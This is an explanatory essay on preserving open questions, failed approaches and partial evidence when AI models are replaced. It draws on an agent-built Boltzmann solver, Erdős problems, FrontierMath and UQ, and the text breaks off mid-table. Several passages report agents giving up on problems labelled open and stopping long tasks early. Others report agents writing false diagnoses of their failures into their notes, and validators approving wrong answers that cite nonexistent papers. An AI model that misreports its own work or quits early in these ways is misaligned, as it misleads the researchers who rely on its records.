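# Keeping open questions alive when AI models are replaced

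## What happens to knowledge when an AI model is replaced

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models replace them about once a year. Research questions can stay open much longer. For example, Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem around 1637, and nobody proved it until the 1990s. When AI models do much of the work on a hard question, they produce many failed attempts and suggestive but inconclusive results. Other people and later models can use this material only if it remains available after the model is replaced, and by default much of it doesn't.

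### Models, context and agents

A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is a program that takes in text and computes what should come next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it computes depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that stay fixed while people use the model. Training sets those numbers. Developers begin with random weights, run the model over an enormous body of text, and adjust the weights again and again so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. As a formula, training searches for weights $\theta$ that make

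$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

as small as possible, where $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of the training text and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to it, given the tokens before it. Later rounds of training, on example conversations and on tasks that a program can score, make the model follow instructions and use tools.

A model stores what it retains from training in its weights, where nobody can look up a fact directly. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) brings together several findings on the problems with this form of storage. A model trained on a fact in one direction may fail to recall it in the other, so it may correctly name someone's mother but fail to name the child when given the mother's name. A fact can be hard to retrieve at all unless the training text stated it in varied ways, and changing one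 fact after training tends to have side effects.

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time: its instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and its own output so far. A model can use a fact in the window without changing its weights. But the window lasts only as long as the session, so the next session starts with the same weights and none of the earlier text. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, calls the window the most ephemeral place to keep information, and adds that a model may fail to retrieve a fact even when it is in the window. Windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens in early GPT models to more than 200,000, which helps within a session. But another survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), points out that a longer window still stores nothing between sessions.

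Gao and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control loop around the model. The harness lets the model act by running the code it writes, putting the result back into the context window, and calling the model again for the next step. It can also save text outside the model, in files or a database. In the documentation for one of its research products, Anthropic defines memory as notes that Claude keeps across sessions and that users can review and edit. Such notes affect the model only when a program copies them into the context window, either at the start of a session or when a search finds them.

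### One finding, followed through a project

In early 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 spent a few days writing a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the statistical pattern of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (2026), by the Anthropic researcher Mishra-Sharma, describes the project. The goal was to match CLASS, an established solver, to within 0.1%. Mishra-Sharma had the agent keep a progress file as a kind of lab notebook. In a sample of what an entry might look like, the agent tried a method called Tsit5 on one set of equations, found the system "too stiff", and switched to Kvaerno5.

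Tsit5 and Kvaerno5 are methods for stepping differential equations forward in time. A system is stiff when it mixes very fast changes with slow ones. On a stiff system, Tsit5 has to take tiny steps to stay stable, even where the solution hardly changes. Kvaerno5 needs more computation per step but can take much longer steps. The finding is small and specific, but it may have taken hours of computing to get.

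When a model discovers something, its weights do not change. At that point the knowledge exists only in the context window, as a run of slow or failed tests and the model's own text about them.

If the agent saved only the code before the session ended, the next session starts with a program that uses Kvaerno5, with no explanation of why and no record of what failed. An agent asked to make the solver faster could reasonably try Tsit5, which needs less computation per step, and lose the same hours again. Mishra-Sharma warns that without a list of failed approaches, "successive sessions will re-attempt the same dead ends." The progress file prevents this if the agent recorded the failure there and the next session loads the file.

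Suppose the laboratory then moves the project to a newer model. Newer models arrive quickly, and four later Opus models are already active alongside Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's public list. Nothing in the newer model's weights reflects the Tsit5 test, but the file is ordinary text that any model can read. The problem is that such files mix facts about the task with advice about a particular model. The equations are stiff whichever model works on them. But Mishra-Sharma also reports that current models sometimes stop before finishing a long task, and describes a workaround in which a loop asks the agent whether it is really done each time it reports that it is. A note recommending that loop is advice about Opus 4.6, and a successor might not need it. Gao and colleagues argue that an agent built on a different model should retest everything it inherits except statements about the environment. They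 also think the usual case is worse than a mixed file, because an upgraded agent typically starts again from raw records.

The last stage is retirement, after which requests to the model fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives February 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Opus 4.6. The progress file survives retirement too, if someone has kept it, but nobody can rerun the agent that wrote it. A later reader might doubt the entry and suspect that the agent chose poor settings for Tsit5 and blamed the method. If the old model were still running, a researcher could give it the same task again and watch what it does. Anthropic counts the loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retiring models.

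However, keeping the old model available would not recover the finding, because a new session with Opus 4.6 starts from weights that never contained it.

### Two ways of making a successor

Developers make a new model in one of two ways, and the difference decides what can pass from old weights to new ones. They can train from scratch, starting from random weights $\theta_0$ on a new body of data $D$:

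$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \text{Train}(\theta_0, D)$$

Or they can take the existing weights and train them further on additional data $D'$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \text{Train}(\theta_{\text{old}}, D')$$

The old weights don't appear in the first formula, so a successor trained from scratch inherits only what is in $D$. $D$ may include much of the old model's output, since developers can train on text that earlier models wrote, and the public web now contains plenty of it. The Tsit5 entry would get into $D$ only if the progress file was public, the developers collected it, and their filters let it through. Even then, a model often can't recall a fact mentioned only once in one file.

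Further training starts from the old weights and changes some of what they encode. The successor usually keeps much of what its predecessor learned in training, although new training can also overwrite old abilities. What an agent finds out during a project stays in the context window and the files, so it reaches the successor's weights only if the developers put records of that project into $D'$. For these findings, the two routes differ less than one might expect, because both depend on somebody having kept a record.

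Outsiders often can't tell which route a company took, because either can lead to a new version number, and several releases can be built on one expensive training run from scratch.

### Where knowledge can survive

After the session ends, something learned in it might remain in four places: people and their organisations, the weights of later models, written records, and the old model itself if someone has preserved it.

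People learn more than they write down. Mishra-Sharma was not an expert on Boltzmann solvers and reports learning a surprising amount of the physics by following the history of changes to the code. Organisations also hold knowledge in routines and tools. A default setting in a shared template can keep steering projects away from the Tsit5 solver years after the last person who knew why has left. Both depend on someone having learned the finding, and heavy use of agents makes that less likely. One employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

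A model's weights best retain knowledge that is general and often repeated. Stiff equations are in the textbooks, so any model trained on textbooks can explain them. But weights tend not to retain specific details, such as the fact that one method failed on one set of equations in one code base. When they do, the details are hard to check. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, describes knowledge held inside a model as efficient to use but often less transparent, and harder to edit safely, than knowledge held outside it.

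A written record reverses most of this. Anyone can read it, correct one line of it, trace it to its source, test it against new data, or give it to a different model. But it contains only what somebody thought to include. Gao and colleagues observe that records often omit where a statement came from and the conditions under which it holds. For example, the note "Tsit5 is too stiff," without the equations or the required accuracy, could lead a later agent to reject a method that would have suited its own problem.

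A preserved model is a stored copy of the old weights. Anthropic has committed to keeping these copies for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again. Someone with access could repeat an old experiment with the original model and find out whether the method or the model caused a failure. They would probably need the old harness too. The weights would not contain the project's notes, so those would have to have survived elsewhere.

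### Why this has become pressing

This matters because models don't last as long as research careers, and they help with more than small chores. Five of the six retired Claude models on Anthropic's list lasted between 12 and 16 months, counting from the date in the model's name. At one generation a year, a question that stays open for thirty years spans about thirty generations of models.

Meanwhile, the work has been moving to AI, most visibly in the laboratories that build it. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its code base, up from low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of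 training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI's agents were independently completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks but failing 75% of one kind of complex coding task.

How much this speeds up research overall is less certain. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders can't fully check it, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of what METR measured also involved tasks with clear answers rather than open questions.

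Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. But the agents proposed and tested the hypotheses themselves, and their work presumably left behind many failed attempts that no person followed closely.

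People at both companies still decide what to pursue, and Anthropic lists recognising "when an approach is a dead end" among the things humans do better for now. Increasingly, they make that judgement about attempts made by somebody else's software, based on whatever the software recorded.

### The three things to keep

The solver project contains an example of each of the three kinds of knowledge most at risk. The first is the open question, which has two or more possible answers that the available evidence does not decide between. The finished solver did not match CLASS acceptably in every regime. If the fault could lie either in how the code models the early universe's change from plasma to gas or in a later stage of the calculation, its location is an open question until a test separates the two. The second is the failed approach, an attempt that did not work under stated conditions,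 such as using Tsit5 on stiff equations. The third is partial evidence, which bears on a question without settling it. For a while the agent tested its code at a single setting of the cosmological parameters. Agreement with CLASS at that setting was real but weak evidence that the code was correct, and a later reader can tell how weak only if the record shows that no other setting was tested.

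## What makes a question open, and what keeps it alive

Philosophers who study the logic of questions usually define a question by its possible answers. Charles Hamblin proposed in 1958 that knowing a question amounts to knowing what would count as an answer to it. On this view, the question of where the fault in the Boltzmann solver lies consists of its two candidate answers, one for each suspected stage of the calculation. In symbols, a question is a set of mutually exclusive answers:

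$$Q = \{a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n\}$$

A question also has a presupposition, which is whatever must be true for any of its answers to be true. The solver question presupposes that the fault lies in one of those two places. If the mismatch came from running CLASS with the wrong settings, both answers would be false, and an agent could spend days looking for evidence to choose between them.

Let $Q_E$ be the set of answers that the evidence $E$ has not ruled out. If $Q_E$ contains two or more answers, the question is open. If it contains one, and the presupposition holds, the question is settled. If it contains none, the presupposition was false and the question dissolves. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, tried to measure how fast the Earth moves through the ether, the medium they thought carried light. Einstein's special theory of relativity did not require an ether, and physicists gave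 up the question without finding a speed.

The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to paint every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For decades the possible answers were 4, 5, 6 and 7. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey, an amateur mathematician, ruled out 4. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that three answers remained in August 2026, and they turned the problem into three separate conjectures for AI systems to attempt. Proving any one would settle the question, but disproving one would still leave two possible answers. Partial evidence often rules out some answers without settling which of the rest is correct. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the answer may be independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, in which case no proof from those axioms could determine it.

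Outside mathematics, evidence rarely rules an answer out completely. It makes some answers less probable, and a field treats an answer as excluded once its probability falls low enough. Fields set different thresholds, so two competent researchers can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a question is open. A later reader who has only the verdict can't tell which threshold the writer used.

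### Abandoned and forgotten questions

Whether a question is open in this sense depends only on the evidence, so a question can be open even when nobody is working on it. It is abandoned if the people who know about it have stopped trying to answer it, and forgotten if nobody who could work on it knows it exists.

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that an unsolved problem usually counts as a real problem for a field only after somebody has solved it. Until then, researchers may not know which field it belongs to. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown described tiny particles jittering in water, and for much of the century scientists disagreed about whether the cause belonged to biology, chemistry or physics. Einstein's 1905 explanation placed it in the theory of heat. Laudan's claim fits mathematics badly, because a problem can be stated exactly and clearly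 belong to mathematics long before anyone solves it. But it fits the odd results that AI agents find during other work, which often have no natural owner.

In 1987, the sociologist of science Robert Merton described what makes such a result useful: "specified ignorance", a statement of what people do not yet know but need to know to get further. "The solver has accuracy problems" is too vague to act on. If a note records the regimes in which the solver departs from CLASS, the two stages under suspicion, and a test that would tell them apart, the next person can start work.

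A question stays alive only if someone still wants the answer. Jane Friedman, in a series of papers from 2013 onwards, treats wondering, curiosity and suspended judgement as attitudes towards questions, just as belief is an attitude towards statements. Friedman argues that it is a mistake to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. Critics reply that people sensibly double-check things they already believe. But people usually stop working on a question once they believe an answer, so a false "solved" label can stop research on a question that is still open. A language model's guess can have the same effect because it looks like an answer.

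A person can wonder about a question on and off for forty years, but a model begins each session without it unless a program supplies it again. It therefore helps to distinguish whether a question is open from whether it is alive. An open question is alive if a person or model that could work on it can find it, understand what would count as an answer, and learn its true status, and has the means and a reason to work on it.

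Fermat's last theorem met some of these conditions better than others. Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book, and others could find it only because his son printed the notes in 1670, after Fermat's death. Almost anyone can understand it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove it at about the age of 11. He started with cubes, not knowing that Euler had dealt with them two centuries earlier. Fermat recorded the theorem's status wrongly, since he claimed a proof that he almost certainly did not have. The means to prove it arrived only in the 1980s, when mathematicians connected the theorem to the study of elliptic curves.

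### When the label "open" is wrong

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, had trouble keeping track of which were solved and which were forgotten. As Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts, Bloom began a list for himself in 2023 and put it on a website. During 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 entries changed from "open" to "solved", some because a reader had rediscovered an old proof.

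In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that the site still listed as open. Some people took this to mean that the model had solved the problems itself, but Bloom objected that it had found papers he didn't know about. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes the method. Researchers gave the model a link to each problem, or a screenshot of it, and told it to search for a solution even though the site listed the problem as open. The site's problem numbers couldn't help locate older papers, because the numbers date only from 2024.

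Bloom, who owns the site, explains in a disclaimer on the problem pages that "open" reflects his current belief, and that there may be literature he is unaware of. The label never meant that nobody had solved the problem, but anyone who skipped the disclaimer would read it that way.

In a larger check in December, described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Google's Gemini on all 700 problems then marked open. An automatic checker passed 212 of its answers as possibly correct, and people could give a definite grade to 200 of those. Of the 200, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, so at least eight of the 700, about 1%, were wrongly marked open. The true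 share could be higher, because the search could only catch cases where the agent produced something correct.

Many of these answers were so easy that nobody had noticed them. One was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realized they were answering Erdős. Marshall Hall had disproved another problem's conjecture in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution of an Erdős problem that no human had solved. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved it in 1977. Such mistakes are probably far rarer for famous problems, which many experts follow, but a long-running AI project would produce mostly obscure ones.

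The other 50 technically correct answers failed for other reasons. Some entries contained copying errors or left out a condition. More often, the agent misread an ambiguous technical term because nobody had told it the site's conventions. In one case the site had copied Erdős's wording accurately, but the wording in his own paper was flawed. So a record can preserve a question's exact words without conveying what its author wanted to know.

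Even a correct label can hinder a model that reads it. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it that a problem's answer was unknown, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was. Staff running the pilot of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* benchmark of unsolved problems also found that models sometimes recognised a problem as open and gave up. Both observations are informal and concern models from around the start of 2026. If newer models behave the same way, it would make sense to keep the status in the record but leave it out of the prompt on some attempts.

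### When "is it true?" closes before "why?"

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Later that week, 25 Fields Medal winners released a declaration against the AI companies' race to solve famous problems (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

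The declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The signatories reason that only someone with new ideas could once solve a famous problem, so a solution was good evidence that such ideas existed. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, often for years, until a student could learn it from a textbook. If a machine supplies the solution and nobody discusses or simplifies it, mathematicians know that a statement is true but may have learned little else.

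"Is it true?" and "why is it true?" are separate questions under the definition given earlier. The first has two possible answers, and a proof or counterexample eliminates one, but nobody can list the possible answers to the second in advance. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen analysed a why-question as a request for a relevant reason that one thing is the case rather than certain alternatives. Relevance depends on the interests and background of whoever is asking, so no proof checker can certify that a why-question has closed.

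In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn thinks the gap between solving a problem and understanding the solution is already wide. He describes many AI solutions as cryptic and full of unnecessary complications, and notes that people get less credit for cleaning up a discovery than for making one. The problem is older than AI. Shinichi Mochizuki's long proof of the abc conjecture appeared in a journal in 2021, but two leading number theorists had reported a serious gap in it, and Cohn writes that the wider community has never fully understood the work. A database field that allows only "open" and "solved" cannot represent a proof that is published but disputed and not widely understood.

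The unit distance result went much better. OpenAI published it alongside a paper in which nine mathematicians commented on the argument and gave a streamlined version. Within weeks people had improved the result, and others used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture. The explanation got plenty of attention because the problem was famous. Mathematicians seem less likely to do the same work for one of several hundred minor results released on a single day.

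Gowers declined to sign the declaration, partly because mathematicians differ in what they want. Some care mainly about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that, while for others it is the reverse, and Gowers doesn't want to call either temperament wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objected in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already rely on some arguments too long for any one person to absorb. Someone who accepts both objections to ranking understanding above solving could still record the two questions separately.

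People would still need a reason to work on the second question. The mathematics educator Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", comparable to the credit mathematicians have traditionally earned by proving open problems. At present, AI's success can instead discourage mathematicians. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that there was no point in trying any more once AI had started to solve them.

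### Questions that a new theory leaves behind

A question can also disappear because a field changes its way of thinking. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn pointed out that a new theory sometimes cannot explain things the old one explained, and that scientists may then stop asking about them. Philosophers call this Kuhn loss.

One of Kuhn's examples is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought was released in burning. They believed that all metals contained it and that ores did not, which explained why metals resemble one another so much more than their ores do. Antoine Lavoisier's theory of oxygen explained burning better but did not explain why metals are alike. Chemists adopted it anyway and stopped pursuing the question. A good answer came only around 1900, when physicists began to explain the shine and conductivity of metals by electrons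 that move freely through them.

During that century the evidence had not settled the question, and anyone could still have understood it, but chemists no longer had a reason to ask it because it no longer had a place in their theory. Something similar could happen on a small scale in the solver project. If the team replaced the troublesome equations with a table of results copied from CLASS, nobody would have a reason to ask which equation was wrong, and the error would still be there for the next person who needed those equations.

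In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang proposes returning to such questions. Chang argues that specialists have to take many things for granted to get anything done, so historians and philosophers can do useful science by pursuing what specialists have set aside. Chang calls this complementary science. One example is the boiling point of water. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century experimenters found that it varied with the material of the vessel and the amount of dissolved air, and that water purged of air could get well above 100 °C before it boiled. Textbooks later gave a single fixed number. Chang repeated some of the old experiments and saw the variation.

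There are good objections. Chemists and engineers never forgot that water can stay liquid above its normal boiling point, so the knowledge was lost mostly from textbooks and general education. Heinz Post argued in 1971 that a successful new theory normally preserves what worked in the old one, which would make serious losses rare. Most discarded questions probably deserved to be discarded. People cite the recoveries that succeeded, but nobody counts the hours spent on old questions that yielded nothing.

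AI has only partly weakened the objection that returning to old questions takes too much work. Feng and colleagues ran their agent on 700 old problems in about a week. The longest and hardest step came afterwards, when people checked whether each answer was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem.

### Who may mark a question closed

Cohn describes a list of open problems as an invitation to others. A well-kept list makes a question easy to find and records its exact wording and status, which is most of what the question needs to stay alive. Two of the lists compared here, the Kourovka Notebook and Bloom's website, are for mathematicians. Group theorists in the Soviet Union started the Notebook in 1965, and a new edition has come out every few years since, while Bloom's website changes from day to day.

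The other two are for testing AI. FrontierMath: Open Problems, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, began with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* requires, at a minimum, that someone posed the problem at least ten years ago and that two independent teams have worked on it. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, on subjects from mathematics to science fiction.

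| List | Who closes an entry | What happens to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Kourovka Notebook | The editors, citing a publication with a complete answer | It keeps its number, gains a comment, and later moves to an archive of solved problems |
| Erdős problems site | Bloom, with help from readers' comments | It stays on the site with a new label |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Epoch AI, after a program accepts the solution and a mathematician confirms it | It leaves the benchmark |
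| UQ | The person who asked, or human reviewers | Nie and colleagues may replace it in a later version |

The Kourovka Notebook is slow, but its old entries remain useful. Its editors mark answers that depend on the classification of finite simple groups, so readers can tell which answers would need rechecking if that theorem's original proof, which runs to thousands of pages, contained an error. *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth, 2026) explains that contributors to the Erdős database use finer labels than "open" and "solved". For example, "falsifiable" marks an open problem that a finite counterexample could disprove, and "independent" marks one that the standard axioms cannot decide. The website hides most of these distinctions because it uses only two colours, red for open and green for solved.

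Bloom's list can also fall behind. Adamczewski and Bloom made a benchmark from 68 of the 652 problems open in August 2026. An AI must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The best of five models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3% on a budget of $300 per problem. In October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 at once, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* shows 576 problems resolved in the whole database on 17 October, only 11 more than Quanta Magazine had counted earlier. Some entries may not have been updated yet because a person still had to read the new proofs.

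Epoch AI can remove a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems while the question is still open. Each problem has a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution, such as a polynomial with certain properties. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* records that staff removed one problem, on how to tell whether a single crossing change can untie a knot, because its verifier would not reliably recognise a correct solution. That problem had the highest of the four importance ratings in the pilot. Staff removed another because they were no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. A verifier can confirm that an object works but can't show that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution in the required form, and it leaves claims of nonexistence to the mathematical community. Since June 2026 it has also stopped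 displaying failed AI attempts. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but someone using the site to find out what remains unknown could easily misread a missing entry.

UQ deals with questions that have no such verifier. Nie and colleagues began with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites. They kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers, and had attracted enough views and votes. Language models then removed questions that were vague, easy or a matter of opinion, leaving 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500. Requiring views and votes makes sense for finding good test questions, but it excludes questions that nobody has looked at, which are the closest to being forgotten.

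The validators built to screen answers are sequences of prompts that ask language models to look for mistakes. They were tested on 500 answers to exam questions with known solutions, and 65 of those answers were correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simply asked whether each answer was right, approved 445 of them, including 59 of the correct ones. The most precise validator required two models to agree through three rounds of checks. It approved 40 answers, of which 16 were correct. Its precision (the share of approved answers that are correct) was therefore 40%, and its recall (the share of correct answers that it approves) was about 25%.

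Precision gets worse as questions get harder. If $b$ is the share of all answers that are correct, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of wrong answers that the validator approves, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

On the exam questions $b$ was 13% and $f$ about 5.5%, which gives the 40%. If only 2% of answers were correct, the same validator would have a precision of about 8%. Results on the unsolved questions were close to that. Of the 144 answers that passed validation, people checked 91 and found 10 correct. A common fault was citing a paper that does not exist. Current models should do better than these ones from 2025, but any validator that sometimes approves wrong answers will be less precise on questions that models rarely get right. A project that let its agents close their own open questions would therefore risk filling its records with false answers, and later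 readers would have little reason to reopen the questions.

Public lists may also now attract too much help. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that people are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a large AI effort to solve it before the original project has time to develop. Tao fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions in response. A private question is safe from such efforts, but it lasts only as long as its owner's interest and files do.

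## What a failed approach teaches, and when to try it again

The sample entry from the solver project lists stiffness as the reason Tsit5 failed. Stiffness is a plausible cause, but the run could also have been slow because the agent coded the equations wrongly, demanded far more accuracy than the project needed, or timed it on a machine that was busy with other work. An agent that inherits the entry has to decide whether to trust it, and the right decision depends on what caused the failure.

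### Four kinds of failure

In an implementation failure, someone carries out the approach incorrectly, usually because of a bug. The approach remains untested, so the next agent should fix the bug and try again. In a method failure, the technique works as designed but doesn't suit the problem, as with Tsit5 on stiff equations. In a hypothesis failure, the idea under test is false. If an agent suspected the code for the early universe's change from plasma to gas, but replacing it with code known to be correct left the same mismatch with CLASS, the fault would lie elsewhere. In a measurement failure, the approach may have worked but the test could not show it, for example because someone ran CLASS with the wrong settings.

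The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) why one failed test rarely tells these apart. An experiment never tests a hypothesis $H$ alone. The prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$, for instance that the code is correct and the instruments work. If the predicted outcome $O$ doesn't appear, logic allows only a weak conclusion:

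$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{therefore} \quad \neg(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n)$$

Something in the bundle is false, and the test does not show what.

Astronomers met this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unknown planet rather than the theory. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had calculated it would be. Mercury strayed too, so Le Verrier predicted another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

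A researcher can narrow the possibilities by testing the parts separately. If the agent's Tsit5 code is fast on equations that aren't stiff, the code is probably fine. But someone has to think of running such a test, and AI agents often settle on a cause too soon. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) notes that a negative result might come from a flawed method or a wrong evaluation set-up, or might be a finding worth pursuing, and that agents lack the domain knowledge to judge which. *Agon* (2026) describes systems that drop an idea after one negative result, when a subtle bug is the more likely explanation.

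Agents also make the opposite mistake. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which the player frees boards by moving screws into empty holes. If the holes fill up before a board comes free, the level is lost, with no message to the player. The researchers restored 24 lost positions and let GPT-5.6 Sol play on. In two thirds of the runs, the model blamed the rejected moves on execution errors, such as a missed click, and only 8 runs recovered. When a sentence in the prompt said that the board needed recovery, 23 of 24 runs recovered.

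The agents then recorded the wrong diagnosis in their notes. Zhang and colleagues had agents replay failed levels with no memory, with the full history, or with a summary that an agent had written. None of the 126 retries succeeded. In all 24 summaries, the agents blamed execution or missing observations, and none identified the lack of free holes. Anyone who later read those summaries would learn what the agent had tried, along with a false reason for its failure.

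### How much one failure should count

Even with the right diagnosis, the weight of a failure depends on who failed. Let $p$ be the probability, before the attempt, that an approach is sound, and let $s$ be the chance that this particular attempter would succeed if it is. Assume that an unsound approach never succeeds. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the approach is sound after one failure:

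$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose the probability that an approach is sound starts at $p = 0.30$. If the attempter would succeed half the time with a sound approach, a failure lowers the probability to $0.15 / 0.85$, or about 0.18. If it would succeed only a tenth of the time, the probability falls to $0.27 / 0.97$, or about 0.28, so we learn almost nothing from the failure. A note that reads "tried this, didn't work" fits both cases, so the record has to show how able the attempter was, including at least the model, the harness, and the time and computing it used.

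Repeated failures count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Three independent failures by the stronger attempter would lower the probability to about 0.05, and ten by the weaker one to about 0.13. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In the screw puzzle, 79% of retries ended in exactly the same dead end as the original attempt. If ten runs fail because of a shared blind spot, they provide little more evidence than one run, and the probability stays near 0.28.

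Researchers can estimate $s$ by giving the attempter similar problems that are known to be solvable. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, did something close to this. They gave AI systems the research questions of three published papers, without the findings or web access, and counted how many findings the systems rediscovered. Station, an environment in which six agents choose their own research directions, recovered 62.7%. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates to others, recovered 15.4% with the same total experiment time. If these rates are used as rough estimates of $s$, a failure by Station would lower a prior of 0.30 to about 0.14, while a failure by Codex would lower it to about 0.27. GPT-5.5 worked in both systems, so a record that named only the model would hide most of this difference. Station's rate also ranged from 41.9% to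 75.8% across the three papers, so the test problems need to resemble the real one closely.

### Records of failure, and a test of them

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) offers the most detailed design so far for keeping this material. It uses "negative knowledge" to mean failed hypotheses, methods that don't work, abandoned routes, the limits within which a result holds, and unexplained anomalies. When an attempt fails, a separate curator agent reads the code, output and notes and writes a short record. Using a separate agent is meant to keep out the failed agent's own account of how close it came to succeeding, which is the weakness of the puzzle summaries. Before the next agent proposes an experiment, it must mark each record as adopted or rejected and justify the choice.

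A record contains the task, the attempted route, the observation, a classification of the failure, the reason for it and a recommended alternative. The curator classifies the failure by choosing from fixed lists:

- **Layer:** implementation, communication or method. Curators working on equations can also choose hypothesis or measurement.
- **Scope:** local, limited to certain conditions, or general.
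- **Degree:** contradicted, partial, inconclusive, unstable, produced by an artefact, or overclaimed.
- **Action:** retry, change the method, narrow the claim, or abandon the route.
- **Risk:** from a minor omission up to false progress.

To fill in the layer and scope fields, the curator has to confront Duhem's problem and decide which of several assumptions a failure counts against, and may decide wrongly. No field records which model made the attempt or how hard it tried. This did little harm in Wang's retry test, where one model made every attempt, but a later generation of models would need the information.

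Wang tested the records with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of coding tasks drawn from published research. The test used the 38 tasks that a program can grade in a fully repeatable way.

| Condition | What the agent saw of earlier failures | Pass rate | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
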